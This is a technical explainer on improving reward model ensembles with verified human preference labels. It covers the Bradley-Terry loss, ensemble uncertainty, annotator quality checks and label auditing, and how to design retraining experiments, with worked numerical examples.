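# Adding verified preference labels to reward model ensembles: effects on accuracy, calibration and detection of poor outputs

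## Reward models, ensembles and what counts as a verified label

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's output and returns a numerical score. Developers train it to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer. Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that score well. Teams also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts and to flag single outputs as probably poor or harmful, so that someone can reject or review them. An ensemble is several reward models trained on the same task with different seeds, data samples or starting weights. Its users combine the members' scores and treat the spread among them, called the disagreement,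 as a sign of uncertainty.

A team that already has a reward model ensemble, and has money for another batch of carefully checked preference labels, needs to know what those labels would improve. Preference data can be expensive. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract for human preference data. The published evidence only partly answers the question, because few experiments vary the number of labels, their quality and the use of an ensemble together. A gain from training a single model on ten times the data may not carry over to a team with four models and a few thousand better labels.

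### From comparisons to scores

A preference label records which of two outputs to the same prompt someone judged better. In OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, an early example from 2020, a person picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and a reward model learned to predict the choice. The label is relative, and as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct.

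To turn comparisons into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, then dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

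The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises, on average over all labelled pairs, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a lease, and the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the label favours A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If the label favours B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. A model with no information would predict 0.5 and have a loss of 0.69 either way.

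The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference shows how strongly each label moves the scores. Its size is 0.31 when the label favours A and 0.69 when it favours B. So if A really is better, a mistaken label moves the scores more than twice as strongly as a correct one would, which is a decent reason to pay for checking labels. But a correct label that overturns a mistake by the model moves the scores just as strongly, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two cases.

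Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to both summaries' scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but leaves the difference at 0.8, the probability at 0.69 and the loss at 0.37. Lambert notes this for a constant added to every score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the constant can differ between prompts. A reward model with scores $r(x,y)$ for output $y$ to prompt $x$ fits the labels exactly as well as one with scores $r(x,y)+C(x)$. In practice a network shares its weights across prompts, so the constants probably don't vary wildly. But the loss doesn't determine them, so an output that scores 1.2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an output that scores 0.7 on another.

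### What an ensemble adds

With $K$ members, the usual summary is the mean score and the standard deviation around it, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward model uncertainty, writes as

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

Suppose four ensemble members score one output 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0. The squared deviations (0.04, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.25) add up to 0.46, and dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.39. A cautious user can subtract the standard deviation from the mean and use 0.61 as the score, which ranks an output lower when the members disagree on it. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this rule, along with the plain mean and the median.

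The free constant can distort the ensemble's mean and spread. Suppose the third member adds 5 to every score for this prompt. No member's preference probabilities change, but the four scores are now 1.2, 0.9, 6.4 and 0.5. The mean rises to 2.25 and the standard deviation to 2.78. Anyone who reads that spread as uncertainty would send an ordinary output to human review.

Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of $r(\text{chosen})+r(\text{rejected})$. For the lease summaries the sum is 1.6, and the penalty moves the scores towards 0.4 and −0.4, which keeps the difference of 0.8 and removes the free constant. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and says that practitioners often miss this step. The other solution is to measure disagreement on the members' pair probabilities, where the constant cancels. Gleave and Irving (2022),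 in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, do that when they choose which pairs to label. It doesn't help with flagging, though, because a single output gives no second score to subtract. Models trained on labels for single outputs, such as toxicity ratings, don't have the free constant.

A small standard deviation among the members' scores also does not rule out an error, because members that learned from the same labels can make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues show an example in which every member of an ensemble gave a good score to a long, rambling reply that failed to address the user's request.

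### Uncertainty that labels can and cannot reduce

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, so more labels can reduce it. For example, an ensemble trained almost entirely on pairs from casual chat may be uncertain about two answers to a question on maritime insurance, and a few hundred labelled pairs on insurance would probably remove most of this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or randomness in the labels, and more labels cannot remove it. If half of all readers prefer one of two competent poems about the sea and half prefer the other, asking ten thousand more readers will only establish the 50–50 split more precisely. Even one person's answers can vary. *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's book lists, among the problems with preferences, that they drift during labelling and depend on context and framing.

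An ensemble offers a rough way to tell the two apart. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification in general, explains that the uncertainty looks aleatoric if every member returns a probability near the middle, and that it is epistemic if the members are individually confident but contradict one another. The average prediction can be the same in both cases. For example, suppose four members all put the probability that A beats B at 0.5, and on another pair put it at 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both pairs. Entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is, can distinguish them. The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the members plus a remainder, and the remainder is the epistemic part.

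| Members' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members (aleatoric) | Remainder (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

A team with a labelling budget should label the second pair and skip the first. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies this idea in a training system. It uses ensemble disagreement to choose which prompts get expensive labels, and a separate filter discards any pair whose average member entropy exceeds 0.6, the entropy of a single member whose probability is about 0.29 or 0.71.

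The split may count some of the model's own uncertainty as aleatoric. A barely trained member gives nearly equal scores to everything, so its probabilities sit near 0.5 because it has learned little, but the formula treats this as aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* reports a result consistent with this. When its experiments varied model size and kept the preference labels the same, the smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, both for ensembles and for other uncertainty methods. Human preferences can't explain that difference because the labels were the same for every model size. The aleatoric term is therefore only an estimate that depends on the ensemble used.

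Repeated labels on the same pair are better evidence. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several annotations per pair and turns the votes into soft labels, so that three votes out of five for A become 0.6. It compares kinds of label and kinds of model, using single reward models rather than ensembles. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the same votes are reduced to "A wins", the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the difference becomes.

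### What "verified" can mean

"Verified" has no standard meaning. A verified label can be defined as a preference label that has passed a stated check beyond one annotator's first judgement, so its reliability depends on the check used.

The verifier is often another person. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-using agents, had three annotators label each item independently, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The labelling and review took roughly 800 hours. In other projects, people check labels that a machine produced. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), rules or a proprietary model first scored the legal answers, and an annotator then checked each resulting preference against a rubric that legal annotators had written. *UniSRM* (2026), on synthetic speech, kept a pair when the majority of human listeners agreed with a label from Google's Gemini.

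Some preference labels can be checked without relying on opinion. Lambert describes pairs in which the chosen answer to a maths problem is right and the rejected one wrong, or in which one poem follows an instruction to start every sentence with the letter g and the other doesn't. A program can check correctness in these pairs at almost no cost, but it can't determine which of two correct proofs a reader would prefer.

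Some labels are verified only by checking that they agree with a model the team trusts. In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, the "oracle" that supplies costly labels is itself a reward model. This makes the experiments cheap and repeatable, but it also means that the oracle's mistakes count as correct labels.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use "verified" in several of these senses. Their human-verified labels come from annotators who must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. The annotators make the final decision. Their "LLM-verified" labels come from language models that are given similar human-labelled examples. Later, they keep millions of pairs whose original label agrees with both a "gold" reward model, trained on the human-verified labels, and at least one other automatic judge.

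One of their experiments shows how much the check matters, though it used single reward models, not ensembles. It varied the quality of the labels added to a starting model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. Labels made with guidance on what to look for in each pair raised it to 72.1, and labels made under the full protocol, with search and other tools, raised it to 74.2. The three groups of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the labelling methods were varied, so the first gain may well be noise. The gain from the full protocol is hard to attribute to noise. Humans had looked at the pairs in all three sets, so any of the sets could loosely be called "human-verified".

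Verifying labels by keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree can make preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 70% of people prefer A on each pair in a group. Two independent annotators will both choose A 49% of the time, both choose B 9% of the time, and disagree the remaining 42%. Among the pairs on which they agree, A wins 49 out of every 58, or 84%, even though neither annotator has made an error. *LegalRewardBench* and *UniSRM* both drop the pairs that fail their check, whereas *OSReward* sends disputed items to a reviewer. Dropping disputed pairs mostly removes mistakes when questions have a right answer, but for questions of taste it removes aleatoric uncertainty from the data, even though people still disagree.

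### Three outcomes that can come apart

The team's extra labels could improve pairwise accuracy, calibration or flagging. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score. Calibration is how closely predicted preference probabilities match the rates at which the predictions prove right. Researchers usually report it as expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. Flagging works if it marks the poor and harmful outputs and few of the good ones.

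Accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Doubling every score in the ensemble therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, but it widens the gap between the lease summaries' scores from 0.8 to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83. If people choose the higher-scoring summary in 69 of 100 such cases, the ensemble with doubled scores is overconfident by 14 percentage points.

In real reward models, accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three single models that differ in training method; accuracy rises from 69.6% to 81.0% to 90.9% while ECE falls from 26.7% to 10.6% to 5.2%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) looks at existing single reward models, with no control over their labels, and finds that the well-calibrated ones also tend to be accurate. The correlation is imperfect, so a team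 that measures only one can't reliably infer the other.

The free constant in a reward model's scores can change which outputs are flagged without affecting accuracy or calibration. Suppose two harmful answers to one prompt score −0.5 and −1.3, and any answer scoring below zero goes to a reviewer. Adding 2 to both scores leaves every pair prediction for that prompt unchanged, so accuracy and calibration stay the same, but both answers now pass. More verified comparisons between these two answers wouldn't fix this, since they can only establish which is less bad. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes the same weakness in models that score outputs one at a time, which need a stable scale across prompts, subjects and styles.

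Gleave and Irving tested how well disagreement among an ensemble's members flags its errors. They used labels drawn from a model whose probabilities they knew exactly, and varied the number and size of the members. The ensemble's average predictions of human choices were well calibrated, but the rank correlation between disagreement and error, where 1 would be a perfect match, never exceeded 0.36. They suspect that the members were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained language model.

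## Checking labels and measuring their quality

Adding more members to an ensemble doesn't correct a wrong label that every member trains on. The team has to catch the mistake before training. It can give annotators better instructions, test them as they work, compare their answers, and have experts or models review the results. Most of the evidence on these checks concerns only the labels. The experiments below that trained or used a reward model did so with a single model, not an ensemble.

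### Guidelines and known-answer questions

The first step is to write guidelines, because two careful annotators with different standards will still disagree. When comparing answers to a question about a tax deadline, one may prefer a blunt, correct answer and the other a friendly answer with a small mistake. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes the guidelines used for a large set of Chinese preference labels. Annotators score each output against written criteria, compare the outputs that tie, rank all the outputs, and check the ranking against the scores. Each type of prompt has its own guidelines, and there are rules for awkward cases such as garbled text.

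Instructions can also create noise. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) gave annotators six grades of preference and no way to declare a tie, except by rejecting both outputs as invalid. They wanted annotators to look harder for differences rather than stay neutral. But annotators who still see no difference have to choose nearly at random.

Golden questions are pairs whose answer the team already knows, mixed in among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good golden question has an answer that hardly anyone would dispute and looks like the other questions. An instruction such as "Please select the first option" has a clear answer, but annotators can easily recognise it as a test. In an experiment with 90 annotators on the recruitment site Prolific, the researchers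 compared such instructions with real preference pairs. Annotators who got every test question right were more accurate on the ordinary questions than those who missed one, and this gap was larger when the test questions were real pairs.

They picked the pairs for which a reward model's predicted probability was furthest from 0.5. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label on more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. The "known" answer still contradicts the human label on some pairs, so they suggest that experts review the candidates.

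They recommend a few tens of known-answer questions, or up to a hundred. A simple calculation shows why a handful isn't enough. Suppose a careful annotator answers 95% of the questions correctly, a random clicker 50%, and someone who pays attention half the time 72.5%. If passing requires 16 correct answers out of 20, the careful annotator almost always passes, the random clicker passes less than 1% of the time, and the half-attentive annotator passes 32% of the time. If passing requires 80 out of 100, the half-attentive annotator passes about 6% of the time.

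A team can also tie pay to the results. The simplest scheme is a bonus for passing, but annotators who know there is a pass mark have little reason to do more than reach it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Humans Help LLMs* how quickly different schemes approach the ideal case, in which the company can observe effort directly. With $n$ monitored labels, the shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under a pass-or-fail bonus and $1/n$ under proportional pay, which rises steadily with measured quality. Going from 25 monitored labels to 100 therefore cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 2.4 under the bonus and 4 under proportional pay. The proofs assume risk-averse annotators who weigh pay against effort, so they are a reason to try proportional pay but don't show that it works in practice.

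For many preference pairs, nobody knows the answer in advance. An expert can label some of an annotator's pairs again and see how often the two agree, but this works badly on contested pairs. In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, the annotator is careful on a share $\eta$ of pairs and guesses on the rest. If a careful annotator prefers A with probability $p$ and the expert prefers A with probability $p_e$, then

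$$P(\text{agree})=\tfrac12+2\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12).$$

If both probabilities are 95%, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a guesser 50%. If both are 60%, the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time, so checking that pair gives the expert almost no information about whether the annotator is careful. For three public datasets, the researchers calculate that an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 pairs per annotator to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. They assume an annotator typically produces 1,000 labels a week, and at that rate the company might as well have the expert do the labelling.

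One proposed check is to ask the annotator some of the same questions twice. A careful annotator who wavers on a tenth of pairs will repeat their first choice 95% of the time, while one who guesses will repeat it 50% of the time. These rates don't depend on how much annotators disagree with each other about the pairs. The test measures attention, not correctness, so an annotator who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score.

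### From agreement to accuracy

The next check is to have two people label the same pair without seeing each other's choice. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which they choose the same output. Some of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is now the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.23/0.5, or 0.46. They have covered a little under half the distance from coin-flipping to perfect agreement.

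Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one answer is rare. Suppose two annotators mark single outputs as harmful or harmless, and each marks 5% as harmful. They would agree by chance 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so raw agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

If every pair has a right answer, and annotators err independently and equally often, agreement also reveals how accurate they are. Two annotators who are each right with probability $a$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

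$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.73.$$

The solution above one half is $a=(1+\sqrt{0.46})/2$, or about 0.84, where 0.46 is kappa. Both labelers are right on 70.4% of pairs and both are wrong on 2.6%. They therefore agree on 73% of pairs, and the agreed label is right for 96% of those. The team can drop the other 27% or pay someone to adjudicate them.

| Procedure | Labels per pair | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right |
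|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1 | 100% | 84% |
| Two annotators, drop disagreements | 2 | 73% | 96% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 100% | 93% |
| Two annotators, a third only if they disagree | 2.27 | 100% | 93% |
| Two annotators, an expert (95% accurate) only if they disagree | 2.27 | 100% | 96% |

A third annotator changes the result only when the first two disagree, so asking three people about every pair is wasteful. Having an expert settle the disputed pairs produces labels as accurate as dropping those pairs would, and it keeps all the data. This assumes the expert is right about 95% of the disputed pairs, which is generous if those pairs are the difficult ones.

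These figures rely on assumptions, and preference data often violates all of them. A pair of outputs may have no right answer. Annotators would also agree 73% of the time if they never made mistakes and 84% of people preferred the same output in each pair. Adjudication would not improve the labels in that case, because each would already record its annotator's preference correctly.

Annotators may also share their mistakes. Suppose that on a tenth of pairs every annotator chooses the worse output, for example because it is long and confident but false. If overall agreement is 73%, agreement on the remaining pairs is 70%, which implies that each annotator is right on about 82% of them. Across all pairs, a single annotator is then right only 73% of the time. Labels on which two annotators agree are right 82% of the time, rather than the 96% expected if mistakes were independent, and a majority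 vote of three is no more accurate. Wen and colleagues found that their human annotators and the language model GPT-4o both tended to choose the longer output when two outputs differed moderately in length. Many of the longer outputs may well have been better, so only part of this shared tendency is error.

Pairs also vary in difficulty. If 40% are so easy that everyone labels them correctly, the same 73% agreement means annotators are right only 66% of the time on the rest. A majority of three would then be right on 84% of all pairs, not the 93% that the simple calculation gives. Dropping pairs on which annotators disagree would leave a dataset with too many easy pairs.

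A team can also overestimate how well its annotators agree if it measures agreement after removing disagreements. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators grade each pair from −3 to 3, kept the three closest grades, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, they would drop a pair graded −3, −1, 2 and 3, because its closest three grades span four points. They then dropped pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.489 on the raw grades, 0.843 after they removed the widely spread grades, and 0.878 after they also removed the pairs that averaged to zero.

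Removing pairs on which annotators disagree can produce increases like these even if the remaining labels are no more accurate. If two people label pairs by flipping coins, they agree on about half of them. Dropping the other half raises raw agreement to 100% and kappa to 1, but the remaining labels are still right only about half the time. The filters probably removed some careless grades, but the initial 0.489 is a better guide to how reliably the annotators judged. The later figures mainly describe how similar the remaining grades are.

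### Two protocols

Wen and colleagues employed 29 annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, and combined several of these checks:

1. The system assigns each prompt by category, according to the annotators' expertise and past performance.
2. Two annotators label it independently and must reach 90% agreement. Each prompt in their benchmark has five outputs and so ten possible pairs, which means that the two may differ on only one pair if the rule applies prompt by prompt.
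3. If they differ, they discuss the case and settle it by the guidelines and not by personal taste.
4. Serious disputes go to the data delivery team, then to the data operations team, and finally to the developers.
5. The delivery team reviews 30% of the finished labels, the operations team makes its own review of 30%, and researchers validate the result. Known-answer items among the review tasks test the reviewers as well, and a later reviewer can reject labels that an earlier one approved.

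Labelling every comparison twice would take the team about 21 working days, before any review. The benchmark has 2,492 prompts with five comparisons each, and each comparison covers three outputs. An annotator completed about 40 comparisons a day, so the whole team completed about 1,160. If the two reviews draw their samples at random and independently, 49% of labels (0.7 × 0.7) receive neither review.

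A team can't use agreement reached through discussion to estimate accuracy, because the annotators are no longer independent, and one may have deferred to the other, more confident one. The team needs to record each annotator's first answer before they talk.

Even under this protocol, annotators' choices sometimes contradicted each other. Different annotators compared overlapping groups of three outputs, and their choices could form a loop, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The researchers treated the outputs in a loop as equally good. About 20% of the human annotations conflicted with the final rankings on prompts from public datasets, and 22% did on prompts from real users. GPT-4o's judgments conflicted with the rankings 26% and 32% of the time, respectively. This comparison is rough because GPT-4o judged two outputs at a time, while the humans judged three.

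The Skywork-Reward-V2 protocol, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, puts more weight on outside evidence. A language model first describes each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the preference is, what a user would want from a good answer, and how to judge the pair. Human annotators edit and verify these descriptions for the labels that will serve as the standard. The protocol requires web searches and code runs. Annotators may also consult chatbots and specialised models for mathematics or programming, but they must make the decision themselves.

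The two protocols catch different mistakes. If two annotators both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will agree on the wrong answer, and a search will correct them. A second reader is more useful for judging whether a condolence letter is too formal, since a search won't settle that. The Skywork tools can also introduce shared errors, because annotators' answers are less independent if they all read the same machine-written guidance and ask the same chatbot.

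### Auditing labels with models

A model can audit far more labels than people can. The usual method is to train a model on the labels and flag those that contradict its predictions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) applies Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, to five public datasets and estimates the label noise rate as the fraction of items flagged.

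| Dataset | Who labelled it | Original form of the label | Flagged by Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and a language model | Severity of harm, 0–3 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | Helpfulness, 0–4 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | Overall score, 1–10 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | Which of two outputs is better | 39.0% |
| SHP | Humans | Which of two outputs is better | 47.8% |

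Pan and colleagues work with labels for single outputs, and the two datasets with very high figures are the two that began as comparisons. The obvious way to convert a comparison is to mark the winner good and the loser bad, which gives one output a misleading label whenever both are good or both are bad. If half of all pairs are like this, a perfect auditor would flag 25% of the outputs even if every comparison were correct. The figure for SHP therefore does not show that nearly half of its preference labels are wrong.

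More generally, a flagged label may be correct, because the auditing model also makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the model picks the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. It flags 26% of the dataset, 8% because the label is wrong and 18% because the model is wrong, so only 31% of the flagged labels are actually wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, it flags 14% of the dataset, and about two thirds of the flagged labels are wrong.

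The labels may still be noisy. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite several papers that report noise above 20% in many preference datasets. Filters can work when the errors are simple. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues flipped a known share of labels at random and trained single models while ignoring the labels that fitted worst. The models did best when the ignored share was close to the flipped share. But random flips are probably easier to find than human mistakes, which cluster on difficult or deceptive pairs.

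To find out how well a model's flags identify wrong labels, people need to recheck some of both the flagged and unflagged labels. For example, suppose a model flags 2,600 of 10,000 labels. Experts recheck 200 flagged labels and find 62 wrong, then recheck 200 unflagged labels and find 5 wrong. The estimated noise rate is 0.26 × 31% + 0.74 × 2.5%, or about 10%, compared with the 26% suggested by the flagged share alone.

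A team with an ensemble can treat a label as suspect if most members prefer the other output. But the members trained on the labels they are checking, which is a problem partly because a member may reproduce a wrong label it has memorised. The team can prevent memorisation from affecting the check by splitting the data and using each member to check only pairs it didn't train on.

Splitting the data doesn't help detect a labelling mistake that runs through all of it. Suppose the shorter answer is better in each of 1,000 pairs, but 700 of the labels favour the longer one. Most labels in every part of the data are then wrong in the same way, so every ensemble member learns to prefer longer answers. Their vote flags the 300 correct labels and none of the 700 wrong ones. If the team flips the flagged labels, all 1,000 will be wrong. The retrained members would also disagree less, which the team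 could easily mistake for an improvement.

A better auditor is trained on separate labels that people have checked. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on their human labels and used it as the auditor to filter labels from GPT-4o. They then trained single reward models on the filtered and unfiltered GPT-4o labels. Filtering raised accuracy on the public-dataset part of their own benchmark from 77.8% to 83.7%. Some of that gain may reflect shared labeling habits, because the same annotation protocol produced the benchmark and the auditor's training labels. But shared habits can't easily explain the gain on RewardBench, an English benchmark made by other researchers, where accuracy rose from 82.2% to 90.9%.

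### When annotators use AI

All of this assumes that people produce the human labels themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers have been fired for using AI to do the work. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said that it bans language models on its projects and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The article gives no rate, so it can't be used to estimate how many labels are affected.

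An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers from using AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern, and must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. They look for signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of these signs appear in written text, so if an annotator only clicks on A or B, a reviewer has little evidence besides speed. Requiring written justifications, as Wang and colleagues did, or highlights of the faulty passages, as Wen and colleagues did, would give reviewers more evidence, although a chatbot can produce both.

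Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Known-answer questions should expose both habits. Repeated questions would expose only the random choices, because someone who always picks the worst output answers consistently. If 5% of labels came from such a contractor and the rest were 84% accurate, overall accuracy would fall to 82.3% with random choices and to 80.6% with deliberately wrong ones, assuming the contractor is as good as the others at telling which output is better.

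Annotators who copy a chatbot are harder to catch, since a good chatbot will get the clear known-answer questions right and will mostly repeat itself. Double annotation can even make things worse. In the earlier example, annotators are right 84% of the time and agree on 73% of pairs. If half of them start copying one chatbot that is right 80% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same pair, agreement rises to 78% and kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.57. But the share of agreed labels that are wrong also rises, from 3.5% to about 9%, because two people who copy the same wrong answer count as confirming each other.

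## Running the retraining rounds and choosing what to label

Once a team has labels it trusts, it can retrain the ensemble on increasing numbers of them and measure what improves. Other factors also change between rounds, such as the random seeds, the tuning and the mix of pairs in the training set, and any of these can move accuracy by a point or two. A sound procedure is to keep these factors fixed where possible and measure the effect of any that still vary.

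### Nested label sets

Suppose the team has 44,000 verified labels. It sets aside 3,000 as a test set and 1,000 as a validation set for choosing training settings, then shuffles the other 40,000. It trains ensembles on the first 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels, and then on all 40,000. Each training set contains the one before it, so the added labels are the only planned difference between rounds. If the team drew four separate sets instead, the set of 10,000 might have a larger share of coding questions than the set of 5,000, and the team could mistake an effect of subject matter for an effect of adding labels.

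The sizes double because learning curves are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on collecting preference labels, argues that a linear scale hides important differences between methods.

The team should split its data by prompt, not by pair. Five outputs for one prompt make ten pairs. If seven of those go into the training set and three into the test set, every output in the test pairs also appears in the training pairs.

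In each round, the team starts from the same pretrained weights, tries the same number of learning rates and training lengths, and compares them on the validation set. Settings that suit 5,000 labels may not suit 40,000, so reusing them could put the larger set at a disadvantage. The team does not use the test set to choose settings or to decide which pairs to label next.

Results from a single shuffle also depend partly on chance, so the team should repeat the whole series with two or three others. It can score each ensemble member alone to get single-model results from the same runs. If it also kept each pair's label from before verification, it can train on both versions and vary quantity, quality and ensembling in one experiment. Four sizes, two versions of the labels, four members and three shuffles make 96 training runs. That is a lot for large models but manageable with the kinds of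 ensemble that need less compute.

### Starting again or carrying on

In each round the team can return to the starting weights and train on all the labels so far, or continue training the previous round's ensemble. Results are easier to interpret if the team returns to the starting weights. An ensemble that continues and trains on all the labels so far in each round will train on the first 5,000 labels four times and the last 20,000 only once, so the result depends on the order in which the labels arrived. If it trains only on the new labels, it may lose some of what it learned from the old ones.

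Starting again each round is manageable when the sizes double. The four rounds go through 75,000 labels in total, compared with 40,000 for an ensemble that sees each label once. The extra training becomes substantial when the rounds are small. Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model after every 64 labels, which makes 3,125 updates over 200,000 labels. Starting again at each update would take about 1,560 times as much training as using each label once. They also ran a version that starts again every 25,600 labels, but comparing the versions doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because they also differed in how they sampled the outputs to be labeled.

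Some methods compromise by not retraining on every label each round. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) keeps all its labels and, after each batch of 64, continues training its ensemble on a random sample of them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) updates a reward model on only the newest label, using a Kalman filter, a method for revising an estimate and its uncertainty as measurements arrive. In simulated control tasks, this approach needed no more labels than an ensemble that retrained every member on all the data, and it ran much faster. The result may not carry over to large language models.

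Continuing to train the same ensemble from round to round can also distort the disagreement between its members. Melikidze and colleagues penalise members for moving away from their random starting weights, which keeps them different from one another, and weaken the penalty as the rounds go on. If disagreement fell over those rounds, the weaker penalty could be part of the reason. Continuing is reasonable in production, but a team measuring a learning curve should retrain from scratch each round.

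### Building the ensemble

The most thorough way to build an ensemble is to pretrain several language models from different seeds and turn each into a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles generalised better than ones whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, but few teams can afford to pretrain even one large model.

A team can instead fine-tune one pretrained model several times, with a different seed each time and often a different bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample is the same size as the training set but is drawn with replacement, so some pairs repeat and others are left out. Each member then trains on about 63% of the distinct pairs ($1-1/e$), or roughly 3,160 out of 5,000. Bootstrapping makes the members differ more, but each also learns from fewer labels, which probably hurts most in the smallest rounds.

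Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights to train by freezing the pretrained weights and training two thin matrices alongside each large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, thin matrices of rank 64 contain 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the original 16.8 million. The ensemble members can share one copy of the frozen model, but each member's thin matrices change the calculation throughout the network, so scoring one output with four members still takes four passes.

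The ensembles that need the least compute put several small networks, called heads, on one shared model. The model converts each output once into a list of numbers, the embedding, from which each head calculates a score. Melikidze and colleagues use 20 heads on a frozen model. Asghari and colleagues use 100, which together add less than 5% to the parameter count of a nine-billion-parameter model. In their design, each head sums the results of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training makes the trainable network compensate for the fixed one on outputs like those in the labelled pairs, so the heads' scores converge on such outputs but still differ on others.

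| Ensemble | What differs between members | Training cost for four members | Passes to score one output | Probable diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining seeds | Everything learned from data | Four pretraining and four fine-tuning runs | 4 | Highest |
| Full fine-tuning, bootstrap samples | Fine-tuning seed and data | Four fine-tuning runs | 4 | Medium |
| LoRA adapters | Adapter weights, sometimes data | Four lighter runs | 4 | Medium to low |
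| Heads on a frozen model | Head weights, sometimes data | About one light run | 1 | Lowest |

Heads can't disagree about something the embedding leaves out. If the frozen model gives nearly the same embedding to "take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg", every head will give the two answers nearly the same score, and the low disagreement would look like confidence.

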